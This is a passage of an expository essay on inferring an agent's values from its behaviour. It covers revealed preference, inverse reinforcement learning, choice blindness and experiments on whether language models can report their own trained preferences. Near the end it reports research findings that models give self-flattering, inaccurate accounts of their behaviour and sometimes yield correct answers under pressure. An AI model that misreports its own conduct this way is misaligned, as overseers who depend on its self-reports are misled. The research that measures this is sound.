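The same method works for money. An agent that always takes a $10 note over a $5 note may want money, or it may like notes with large numbers on them. More choices between the same two notes won't show which. A choice between one $10 note and three $5 notes will, because an agent that wants money will take the three $5 notes and one that likes large numbers will take the $10 note.

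In the story, the philosophers don't accept the result. They say that refusing the increase to its counter must have been worth more than ten stamps to the robot on some inner scale, which they call "stampyness". When the robot turns down an astronomically large increase, they conclude that refusing it must be worth even more. When it takes a stamp instead of having the counter set to its maximum, they invent a second hidden counter. Their first hypothesis was good because it could fail, but they have replaced it with the claim that the robot maximises whatever would explain its latest choice. Soares compares this to the view that people only seek pleasure, whose defenders say that anyone who gives money to charity must enjoy giving it more than spending it.

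### When a set of choices fits some utility function

Economists have worked out how much they can infer about a person's goals without guessing them first. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study consumers without measuring anything in their heads, an approach he later called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. She is inconsistent if, on a different day, she buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

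Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she spends $10 on four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so she chose Monday's basket over Tuesday's with $2 left over, and then did the reverse. No fixed set of wants in which more is better explains both purchases. If she had bought Tuesday's basket on Monday and Monday's on Tuesday, such a set of wants could have explained both.

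With more purchases, an inconsistency can also run through a chain, as when the shopper prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function that always favours having more fits a finite list of prices and purchases if and only if the list contains no such circle. This means that no chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another that the shopper bought when the first was strictly cheaper. He also showed how to construct the function from the list. A later refinement measures how badly a shopper fails this test by the share of her budget she seems to waste, which is up to 20% in the example.

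The condition that the function favours having more rules out a function that gives every basket the same value. Such a function would fit any purchases, because every choice would be equally good.

Passing Afriat's test shows that an agent's choices fit some goal, but not which one. An agent that takes $5 over $10 every day is consistent if we allow it to prefer the $5. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept revealed preference as an approximation that often works, but warn against taking it too far. Someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved didn't necessarily want to fail.

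### "Maximises money" and "maximises something"

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, knows what they are worth and rarely makes mistakes. If it maximises money, it won't keep taking the $5. The assumption that it maximises something rules out much less. Even taking the $5 on Monday and the $10 on Tuesday could fit that assumption, because the agent might prefer $5 notes on Mondays.

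If we allow any goal, however contrived, we can find one that fits any behaviour. A reward function scores how much an agent wants to take each act in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation maximises this reward.

The same trick works for agents that don't always do the same thing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring goals from behaviour in economics and machine learning. Many of these methods assume that an agent takes better options more often but not always, so that in a single choice the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Rawat and Rust point out that you can always set the reward of an act to the logarithm of its probability.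 For an agent that takes the $10 nine times in ten, the rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the $10 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the $5. These rewards fit the choices perfectly, but they only restate how often the agent takes each note. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a reward exists for any agent that gives every option some chance, and that it need not be the agent's real reward.

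Economists have argued for decades about whether their assumption that people maximise is empty in this way. Terence Hutchison complained in 1938 that much of pure economic theory consisted of tautologies, which no observation could contradict. He also objected that assuming rational choice means tacitly assuming that people know the future perfectly. If they don't, what they must do to maximise depends on what they expect.

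In 1953, Milton Friedman replied to similar critics that economists should judge an assumption by its predictions. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming he knows the geometry, even if he has never studied it. An agent could likewise say only that it chooses as if it wanted money. This is enough to predict its next choice between two notes, but it helps less in a new kind of situation, where two "as if" descriptions that have given the same predictions so far may give different ones.

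Lawrence Boland took a third position in 1981. According to the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, he stated the assumption as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". No number of examples can prove the "all", and no observation can refute the "something", because showing that a person doesn't maximise money doesn't show that she maximises nothing. Boland still held that the statement isn't a tautology, because it could be false even if nobody could show it. He later wrote that when evidence rules out one utility function, a defender of the theory can always propose another, and does so whether or not the theory is true.

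Mongin notes that some individual axioms of utility theory have the same "for all, there is some" form, but that Boland's claim was about the hypothesis as a whole. That claim depends on what may count as "something". If it includes a taste for doing whatever one does, the hypothesis can't be false, and Hutchison was right about it. If it has to be a utility function over baskets of goods that always rises with quantity, Afriat's test can refute the hypothesis with two shopping trips. Boland's version lies between these, where the "something" isn't trivial but nobody has specified it in advance.

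The commenter was therefore right that "I maximise money" is an empirical claim. But if an agent changes what it says it maximises each time it chooses $5, it is claiming only that it maximises something, and it no longer learns about itself from its choices.

### What the behaviour of a perfect maximiser leaves open

Even a specific goal can be hard to infer from behaviour. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of observed behaviour can show which set of values an agent has. Machine learning researchers study it because they want machines to learn goals from demonstrations, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

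In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the agent chooses perfectly and, for two of their three methods, that the observer knows its whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found that a large set of reward functions fits the agent's behaviour. Mario Martin points out in a lecture that this set always includes the function that gives zero to everything, because every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggest picking a reward for which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among the functions that fit, but it isn't evidence that the agent has the chosen reward.

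An example shows why the problem goes beyond such trivial answers. An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with $10 and the right door to a room with $5. Two reward functions are:

- *Wants money*: nothing for going through either door, 10 for picking up the $10, and 5 for picking up the $5.
- *Likes doors*: 10 for going through the left door, 5 for going through the right door, and nothing for picking up money.

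Both agents go left, and both get the same total from each route. They would keep behaving identically unless somebody swapped the rooms and told them. Then the agent that wants money would go right, and the one that likes doors would still go left.

The second function comes from the first by a general recipe called potential shaping. In the form that Rawat and Rust give, it is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

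Here s is the situation, a is the act, β is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with the present one, and h can be any function of the situation. In the example, β is 1, and h is 10 in the room with the $10, 5 in the other room, and 0 everywhere else. The recipe adds reward when an act leads to a good situation and subtracts it again once the agent is there, so it never changes which acts are best as long as each act leads where it did before.

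In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, if an agent chooses with the kind of randomness described above, an observer can recover its rewards by watching it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. Rawat and Rust add that this leaves only a constant undetermined. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a very general setting, behaviour in a single environment fixes the rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for things that never happen.

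*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data leave uncertain about an agent's goals. It shows that an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that doesn't. An agent that always takes the larger sum shows only how it ranks the sums. Suppose instead that it takes $10 over $5 nine times in ten, and also $20 over $10 nine times in ten. If it makes more mistakes when two options are closer in value to it, going from $5 to $10 must matter to it as much as going from $10 to $20.

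This inference holds only if the agent's mistakes follow exactly the assumed pattern. If the agent is more careful when larger sums are at stake, the same record means that the second step matters less to it than the first. Choices between gambles avoid the problem because they don't rely on mistakes. If an agent that never makes mistakes is indifferent between a sure $10 and a coin toss for $5 or $20, then it values $10 halfway between $5 and $20.

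Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses, though they point out that people rarely fit either of the usual models. They also prove how badly a goal learned in one environment can transfer to another. If rewards may depend on where an act leads, an observer who has only seen the left door lead to the $10 has learned nothing about the reward for going through it and finding $5. When the new environment works differently, an inferred reward can take almost any value and still fit everything the observer saw.

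Beliefs add further unknowns. Rawat and Rust count 10 independent numbers in the policy of an agent with two options in each of ten situations, but 211 in its rewards, beliefs and patience together. An observer has to assume most of the 211 to work out the rest. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, and then infer what they want. Researchers can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so researchers could use their choices of where to serve to work out what they believed about their chances.

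This matters less when nobody needs to know the agent's exact goal. An observer who only wants to predict which door the agent will take can use either reward function until somebody swaps the rooms. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh time, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24% without needing to establish exactly why travellers prefer flat roads.

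Even this weaker aim can fail. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) watches how a player responds to another player and tries to infer rewards that would lead to nearly the same responses, even if they aren't the player's exact rewards. In some games, no amount of observation achieves this if both players stick to one fixed way of playing. Rare acts also make it slow to recover the exact rewards. An agent that takes the $5 once in 10,000 choices would have to make about a million choices before anyone had seen a hundred exceptions.

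### When the agent's competence is also unknown

Unlike the work described so far, Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume how the agent gets from its goals to its acts. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", meaning everything that turns what the agent wants into what it does, including its biases. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy still has to work out both parts.

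Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce the policy. For an agent that always takes the $10, the possible explanations include these:

- It wants money and chooses well.
- It wants to have as little money as possible and always picks the worst option for its purpose.
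- It wants nothing and takes the $10 anyway.
- It wants to do whatever it does, and chooses well.

Swapping the doors or offering three $5 notes won't distinguish between the explanations. The agent's policy already specifies what it would do in those cases, and each explanation fits the whole policy. Every explanation gives the agent's behaviour the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

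When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Turning "wants money and chooses well" into "hates money and chooses badly" takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The third and fourth explanations need little more than a description of the policy itself, which any explanation has to include in some form.

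They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept for a human's behaviour is more complicated than these empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, people's willingness to pay shifts when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and it seems to shift more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is a conjecture, and it seems weaker for simple agents, since "wants money and chooses well" is about as short as an explanation can be. But the minus signs add as little complexity for a simple agent as for a human.

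Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone does to help the agent, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Yet people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a typical mistake, and can't have learned them from behaviour alone.

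The philosopher Donald Davidson had reached a related conclusion in essays such as *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974). He argued that we have to assume people are mostly rational to work out what they believe and want, so we can't work that out first and only then ask whether they are rational.

In 1926 Frank Ramsey devised a method, which Davidson admired, for separating an agent's beliefs from its values. It works only for an agent whose choices are already consistent. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to $5, but doesn't care whether it gets $10 if it rains and $5 if it stays dry, or the other way round. Then it must think rain and dry weather equally likely. An observer can now use gambles on rain to measure how much the agent wants other things, and then use those values to measure its other beliefs. But an agent that picks gambles at random would also show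 no steady preference between the two bets, and the observer would learn nothing about its beliefs about the weather.

Davidson holds that being largely rational is part of having beliefs and desires. On his view, a creature that supposedly hated money but did everything it could to acquire it, and whose other aims and acts were all reversed in the same way, would simply be a creature that liked money. Armstrong and Mindermann instead treat rationality as an extra assumption that could be wrong about a particular agent. Davidson's view is attractive in the case of complete reversal, since it is hard to say what the hatred would consist in. It doesn't settle ordinary cases, where a mostly sensible person has either an unusual wish or a bad habit.

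Neither view justifies the five-and-ten reasoner's assumption that it maximises money. Even if we assume that an agent is broadly rational, it may not want money, and it may sometimes make mistakes.

### Whether the agent's own code settles the matter

An agent might seem better placed than an outside observer to learn its own goals, because it can examine its own workings. *Learning human preferences*, a post on system identification and human goals, distinguishes several kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowing what the agent would do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge adds the internal mechanism, and structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts mean, for instance that one of them holds beliefs and another preferences.

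An agent that can read its own code can run it on situations it has never met. It can then find out whether it would follow the money or the door without waiting for somebody to swap the rooms. This can be enough to settle whether it takes whichever option yields the most money, because that is a question about what the agent does.

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the agent's complete policy, and the observer still cannot tell what the agent wants. Knowing the mechanism behind the agent's choices helps only if something in it shows which parts are goals. Suppose one program gives each note a number equal to its value and returns the note with the highest number. Another gives each note a number equal to minus its value and returns the note with the lowest. A programmer might label the numbers "benefit" in the first program and "cost" in the second, but she could label them "temperature"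 in both without changing how the programs run.

The agent can test the labels by changing one part at a time. A part that holds beliefs should change when the agent sees new evidence, such as a closer look at the notes. A part that holds goals should stay the same when the evidence changes, and altering it should redirect the agent's choices across many different situations. If a program has parts that behave this way, that is good evidence for the labels. Some programs have no such parts, and what an onlooker would call the agent's preferences may then be a summary of thousands of numbers that the program never combines. People face a further difficulty if Carruthers is right that they know their own reasoning only by interpreting it.

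An agent that only has to choose between two banknotes can leave much of the question of what its goals are open. The question becomes harder to avoid when the agent wants to write a successor with the same goals and better judgement. If its code leads it to take the $5 note on Mondays, the agent has to decide whether to copy that behaviour as something it wants or correct it as a mistake, and it may not be able to tell which from its code alone.

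## Experiments on how people and language models know what they value

If an agent's code doesn't settle whether it wants the $5 note on Mondays, somebody could ask it. People and large language models (the programs behind chatbots) can describe what they want and how they choose, and experimenters can compare these descriptions with the choices they observe. The comparison requires some independent knowledge of what led to the choices. Researchers have obtained this by secretly swapping the options, fitting statistical models to long series of choices, and training language models on rules that the researchers wrote.

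### Inferring an attitude from an act

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. He called this self-perception theory. In his example, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread gives the same answer his wife would give, that he must like it because he is always eating it. Bem thought that when a person's inner signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, he is in the same position as an onlooker. This is close to Ryle's view of self-knowledge, but Bem wanted a theory that experiments could test.

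He applied it to a result from 1959. Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that an hour of dull tasks was enjoyable. Afterwards, the students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A student with only $1 to justify a lie could reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fun.

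Bem thought that an onlooker's reasoning would produce the same result without any discomfort. Suppose, with invented figures, that an onlooker starts out 50% sure that a student liked the tasks. Nearly anybody would praise the tasks for $20, so the onlooker learns almost nothing from the praise. For $1, perhaps 80% of the students who liked the tasks would praise them, but only 20% of those who didn't. An onlooker who hears the praise should now be 80% sure that the student liked the tasks. When Bem described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part, their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings.

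This shows that inference from behaviour could explain the ratings, but not that the students made this inference. In 1977 Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed that each theory is right about different cases. People infer an attitude from an act that roughly fits what they already think, and feel dissonance when the act clearly contradicts it. On that view, someone with a firm attitude towards money would learn little about it by inferring it from their own behaviour, as Bem described.

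Also in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people are largely unaware of what causes their choices, and that when asked for reasons, they draw on common theories about why anybody would do such a thing. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing that they were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

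The shoppers were wrong about the effect of position, but they may still have known their reasons for choosing. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and keeps preferring the latest one unless it seems worse. She will usually end up with the pair on the right. If she says she took it because it seemed at least as good as the others, she is reporting her reason correctly, though she hasn't noticed how the order in which she looked affected her choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised an objection of this sort in 2014.

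Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as people who had been in it. This fits their view that both groups rely on common theories, although two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A better test would be whether people explain their own choices more accurately than onlookers do.

### Defending a choice one did not make

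Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article had become famous without starting a line of experiments. A year earlier, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had introduced choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome doesn't match one's choice. They asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then covertly switched some of the faces.

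NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose one from each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these six cases, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had just turned down.

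Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they only said afterwards that they had suspected. Most gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some of these reasons can't have led to the real choice. One participant mentioned liking earrings, for example, but only the woman in the rejected photograph was wearing any.

These participants resemble an agent that checks its bank statement to find out which note it took, after somebody has altered the statement. Each participant believes "I chose this face" and "I choose the face I find more attractive", and infers that this face must have been the more attractive one. This is step 4 of the five-and-ten argument, except that the participant has already chosen and is wrong about which face. The inference is reasonable, since people are normally handed the photograph they chose. But the result shows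 that people can find reasons for a supposed choice without remembering what led them to make it.

The experiment can't show that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices. The explanations of swapped and unswapped choices were hard to tell apart, as we would expect if both came from the same process. But a person could recall her real reasons when nothing has changed, and infer them only when her memory conflicts with the evidence. The choices also had no consequences, and participants had little need to remember which of two strangers they preferred.

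Politics is a harder test because people often care about their answers. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed voters before a Swedish general election on issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly altered the replies so that each voter appeared to belong to the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain those replies. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered replies, and many then said they would consider voting for the other side.

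A similar study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), didn't repeat this last result and found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about altered replies than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So a participant who defends an altered reply may still retain some trace of the original.

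False feedback can also affect what people later say they think. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants responded to a set of statements and then discussed their answers, some of which the experimenters had altered. Later, they tried to remember their original answers. When they had missed an alteration, they moved their answer towards it 68% of the time, whereas they changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. Random drift is unlikely to explain this difference, even if people miss alterations mainly where they have no firm opinion, because drift should go both ways and only 2% of the answers with missed alterations changed in some other way.

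People also come to like the swapped-in option more. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies that found this effect within seconds of the choice. In a 2014 study by Johansson and others, participants who were offered the same pair of faces again became more likely to choose the one they had first rejected. *Depolarizing American voters*, which used false survey feedback in the United States, explains such changes much as Bem would. Participants look at their supposed answers and infer their reasons from them. These voters became more open to the other candidate, at least momentarily, but a brief shift in attitude is weak evidence about lasting values.

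People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This also changed their later preferences. They seem to have inferred which face they had chosen from their hand movements, even though the face was in front of them.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

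People's preferences can shift after a choice even when nobody deceives them, according to research that Jack Brehm began in 1956. He asked women to rate household products, let each of them choose one of two similarly rated products as a gift, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings usually rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more, which dissonance theory and self-perception theory can both explain.

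In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would spread apart in this way even if choosing had no effect. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what the person liked all along. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, but really likes one at 6 and the other at 4, with each equally likely to be the one she prefers. She chooses the one she really likes better 80% of the time. On average, she likes what she chooses at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 and what she rejects at 4.4. If her second ratings are right on average, the gap between the two products grows from 0 to 1.2 without any change in what she likes.

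Chen and Risen tested this by having people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still spread apart in favour of the option people later chose. The choice couldn't have caused this, so at least part of the spread in the older studies was a statistical effect. For decades, researchers had treated the choice as a cause of people's preferences when it was partly evidence of preferences they already had.

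One remedy is to measure this spread in people who choose after both ratings and subtract it from the spread in people who choose after the first rating but before the second. Another is to use choices that can't reveal an existing preference, so any later change must have another cause. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the methods, describes experiments of this kind in which children chose between objects they couldn't see, and monkeys only appeared to choose for themselves. According to the review, these particular experiments had other flaws that make the results hard to interpret.

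*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues had adults make blind choices. The participants believed that they were choosing between options flashed too briefly to see, but the options were dummies. They later rated the "chosen" options more highly if they believed that they had made the choice themselves, but not if they believed that a computer had made it. This fits self-perception theory well, since only a person's own choice is evidence of what they like.

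Not every experiment has found the effect. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made blind choices between pictures of landscapes that they liked equally, and their ratings of the chosen and rejected pictures didn't change by significantly different amounts. The effect is small on average, so a study of this size could easily miss it, and pooling many studies makes it easier to detect. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Maya Enisman and colleagues pooled only experiments that had dealt with Chen and Risen's objection, and concluded that choices change preferences as well as reflect them.

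If so, an agent can't treat its successive choices as separate measurements of the same fixed preference. Suppose it takes the $5 on Monday by accident, comes to like $5 notes slightly more as a result, and takes the $5 again on Tuesday. Under the calculations in the previous section, the second choice would count as further evidence of what the agent wanted all along, although Monday's accident partly caused it. But the pooled studies measure changes in ratings of fairly similar options, and we shouldn't expect an accidental choice to make a person prefer $5 to $10.

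### Choosing for the sake of good news

In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people self-signal, using a problem much like the smoking lesion. Students held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two tests, the researchers told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with a longer life. They told some students that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it for less time.

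The students tended to change how long they held an arm in cold water in whichever direction indicated a healthy heart, although this can't change what kind of heart one has. Most of them denied that they had done this on purpose. Those who admitted it were less inclined to believe they had the healthier heart, which was reasonable because they knew why they had kept their arm in the water.

Expectation might explain part of this result, because a student who was already confident of having a healthy heart might have expected the water to hurt less, and so felt less pain. But Quattrone and Tversky found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where pain played no part. Students imagined that they supported one party in a close election. They were more willing to vote if they had read that turnout among their own party's supporters would decide the result than if they had read that unaligned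 voters would. One vote makes equally little difference in both cases, but in the first it is better evidence that like-minded people will vote too. The election was imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show how many people vote for this reason.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec later wrote down a model of such choices. A person has some disposition that affects her choices but that she can't observe directly, much like Demski's robots. She values an act for what it brings about and also for what it indicates:

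value of act = u(act, disposition) + λ × Σ P(d | act) × v(d)

Here u is the ordinary value of the act for someone with her actual disposition. The sum runs over every disposition d that she might have, P(d | act) is the probability that she has d given that she does the act, v(d) is how much she would like to have d, and λ is how much she cares about what she learns about her disposition from the act.

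Suppose, with invented figures, that people can keep $10 or leave it for a friend. Half of them are generous and prefer to leave it. The other half are selfish and lose 3 in ordinary value if they leave it. Being certain that one is generous is worth 5, being certain that one is selfish is worth nothing, and λ is 1. If a selfish person treats leaving the money as proof that she is generous, leaving it is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, so she leaves it.

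But if every selfish person gave, a gift would no longer be evidence of generosity. Someone who took her own motives into account would think it only 50% likely that she was generous, so the news would be worth 2.5, less than the gift costs her. The news is worth exactly what the gift costs when two-thirds of the selfish people give. A giver is then 60% likely to be generous, and the news is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. If nobody had cared about the news, a single gift would have made the giver certain that she was generous.

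A gift is then weaker evidence, as smoking was among Demski's evidential robots. Bodner and Prelec allow for people who still take their own acts at face value, as the students who denied trying to influence the result may have done. An agent that wants to find out whether it maximises money should therefore pay most attention to choices it made before it started wondering, or when it had some other reason to choose carefully.

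### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The experiments so far suggest that people don't know their own values well, but they mostly measure whether an experimenter can mislead people, not how accurate people are when nobody tries to mislead them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total.

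In three of the studies, each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices, and compared those weights with the participants' reports. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes in the standard way, though much earlier research had assumed that everybody did.

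The reports were surprisingly accurate. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Around half of the participants who chose homes had an easier task, because they used a single attribute and only had to say which one. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants found it harder to say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

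Morris and colleagues also tested whether participants knew more about their choices than an onlooker could. Each onlooker saw all of one participant's choices and earned more for describing that person's weights accurately. The onlookers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants. So onlookers could work out a good deal from behaviour alone, as Bem would expect, but the participants knew more.

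Participants could have got that extra knowledge without observing their own thinking. A participant might remember earlier house-hunting, or have a theory about herself that happens to be right. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think it can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate, and onlookers who resembled the participant in age, background and similar traits did no better than other onlookers.

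These results conflict less with choice blindness than they seem to. Participants in the study of homes described a pattern across 100 choices, using attributes that the table had already named, whereas participants in the choice blindness study had to explain a single choice between faces while holding the photograph they had not chosen. Someone could know that she cares about the size of a home and still not notice that the estate agent has shown her the wrong one. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and accept that people may know less about what influences their choices when no table lists those influences.

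Accuracy also varied widely around the averages. Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of their own insight didn't predict who would do well. An agent therefore can't treat feeling sure of its own values as evidence that it knows them. Experts also misjudged the result for homes. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted it, only three expected a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average prediction was 0.44.

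A person can accurately report the weights she gives things when choosing and still be wrong about what she values, because those weights also reflect any mistakes behind her choices, such as misunderstanding the scale for traffic noise.

### Language models trained to follow a known rule

Researchers can train a language model to have a known preference, then test whether it describes that preference correctly. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples that follow a rule without stating it, and then ask the model how it chooses. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). One of their models learned from examples to prefer risky lotteries and described itself as risk-seeking. Another learned to write insecure code and, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts, could state that its code was insecure.

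Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these tests on smaller models whose workings they could inspect. The models described the trained behaviour correctly in all of their answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 56% to 66% of those about a word game. The researchers then replaced the training with a single fixed set of numbers, added to the model's internal activity for every question, and got almost exactly the same self-descriptions.

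With such a simple mechanism, it is unclear what the model knows. A constant push towards risk could make the model both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if it has no access to how it chooses. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley's result requires the models to use privileged access to their own internals. This seems too strong, because training on risky choices may also have trained the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

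Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the rule much harder to guess. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each five random weights for things like ceiling height. They then fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The models learned to choose roughly as the characters would. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' choices. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

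Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had trained into them. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that the fine-tuning may instead have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model retrieves without monitoring any decision. A person who says she is allergic to nuts is usually also retrieving a stored fact.

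In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for a shared cause of the choices and the reports. They repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, a freely downloadable family of models. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report its weights with any accuracy, and only late in training. Partway through training, the choices of a tuned version of this model had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By a later stage the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. An agent can therefore follow a rule for some time before it can describe it.

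Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same new character. One model in each pair reported its weights accurately and the other didn't. The researchers measured how much each added part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means that the two tasks use the parts in the same proportions, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Switching on the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. This is the best evidence so far that some reports draw on whatever drives the choice. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't conclude from a low score that a particular model is making up its answer. Both tasks could also use a shared store of facts about the character without the model observing itself choosing.

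### What models say about their ordinary behaviour

Models are much worse at describing behaviour that nobody has trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, including some that measure how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure or breaks a policy. The models' predictions of how their behaviour would vary between situations had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions.

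Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", again showing them the questions. These answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering, since it admitted to less harmful behaviour than it expected of AI agents in general. Recent, more capable models showed no clear improvement, although the data can't rule out a small one. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the models seem to apply a common theory to themselves.

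These results may differ from Plunkett's because the model has to report a different kind of fact. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's computation for a prompt contains information about what it will do in response to that prompt, but that no single computation contains information about how often it does something across many situations. Unlike "I would take this $10 note", "I maximise money" is a claim about many choices, so it is the kind of claim that models report badly.

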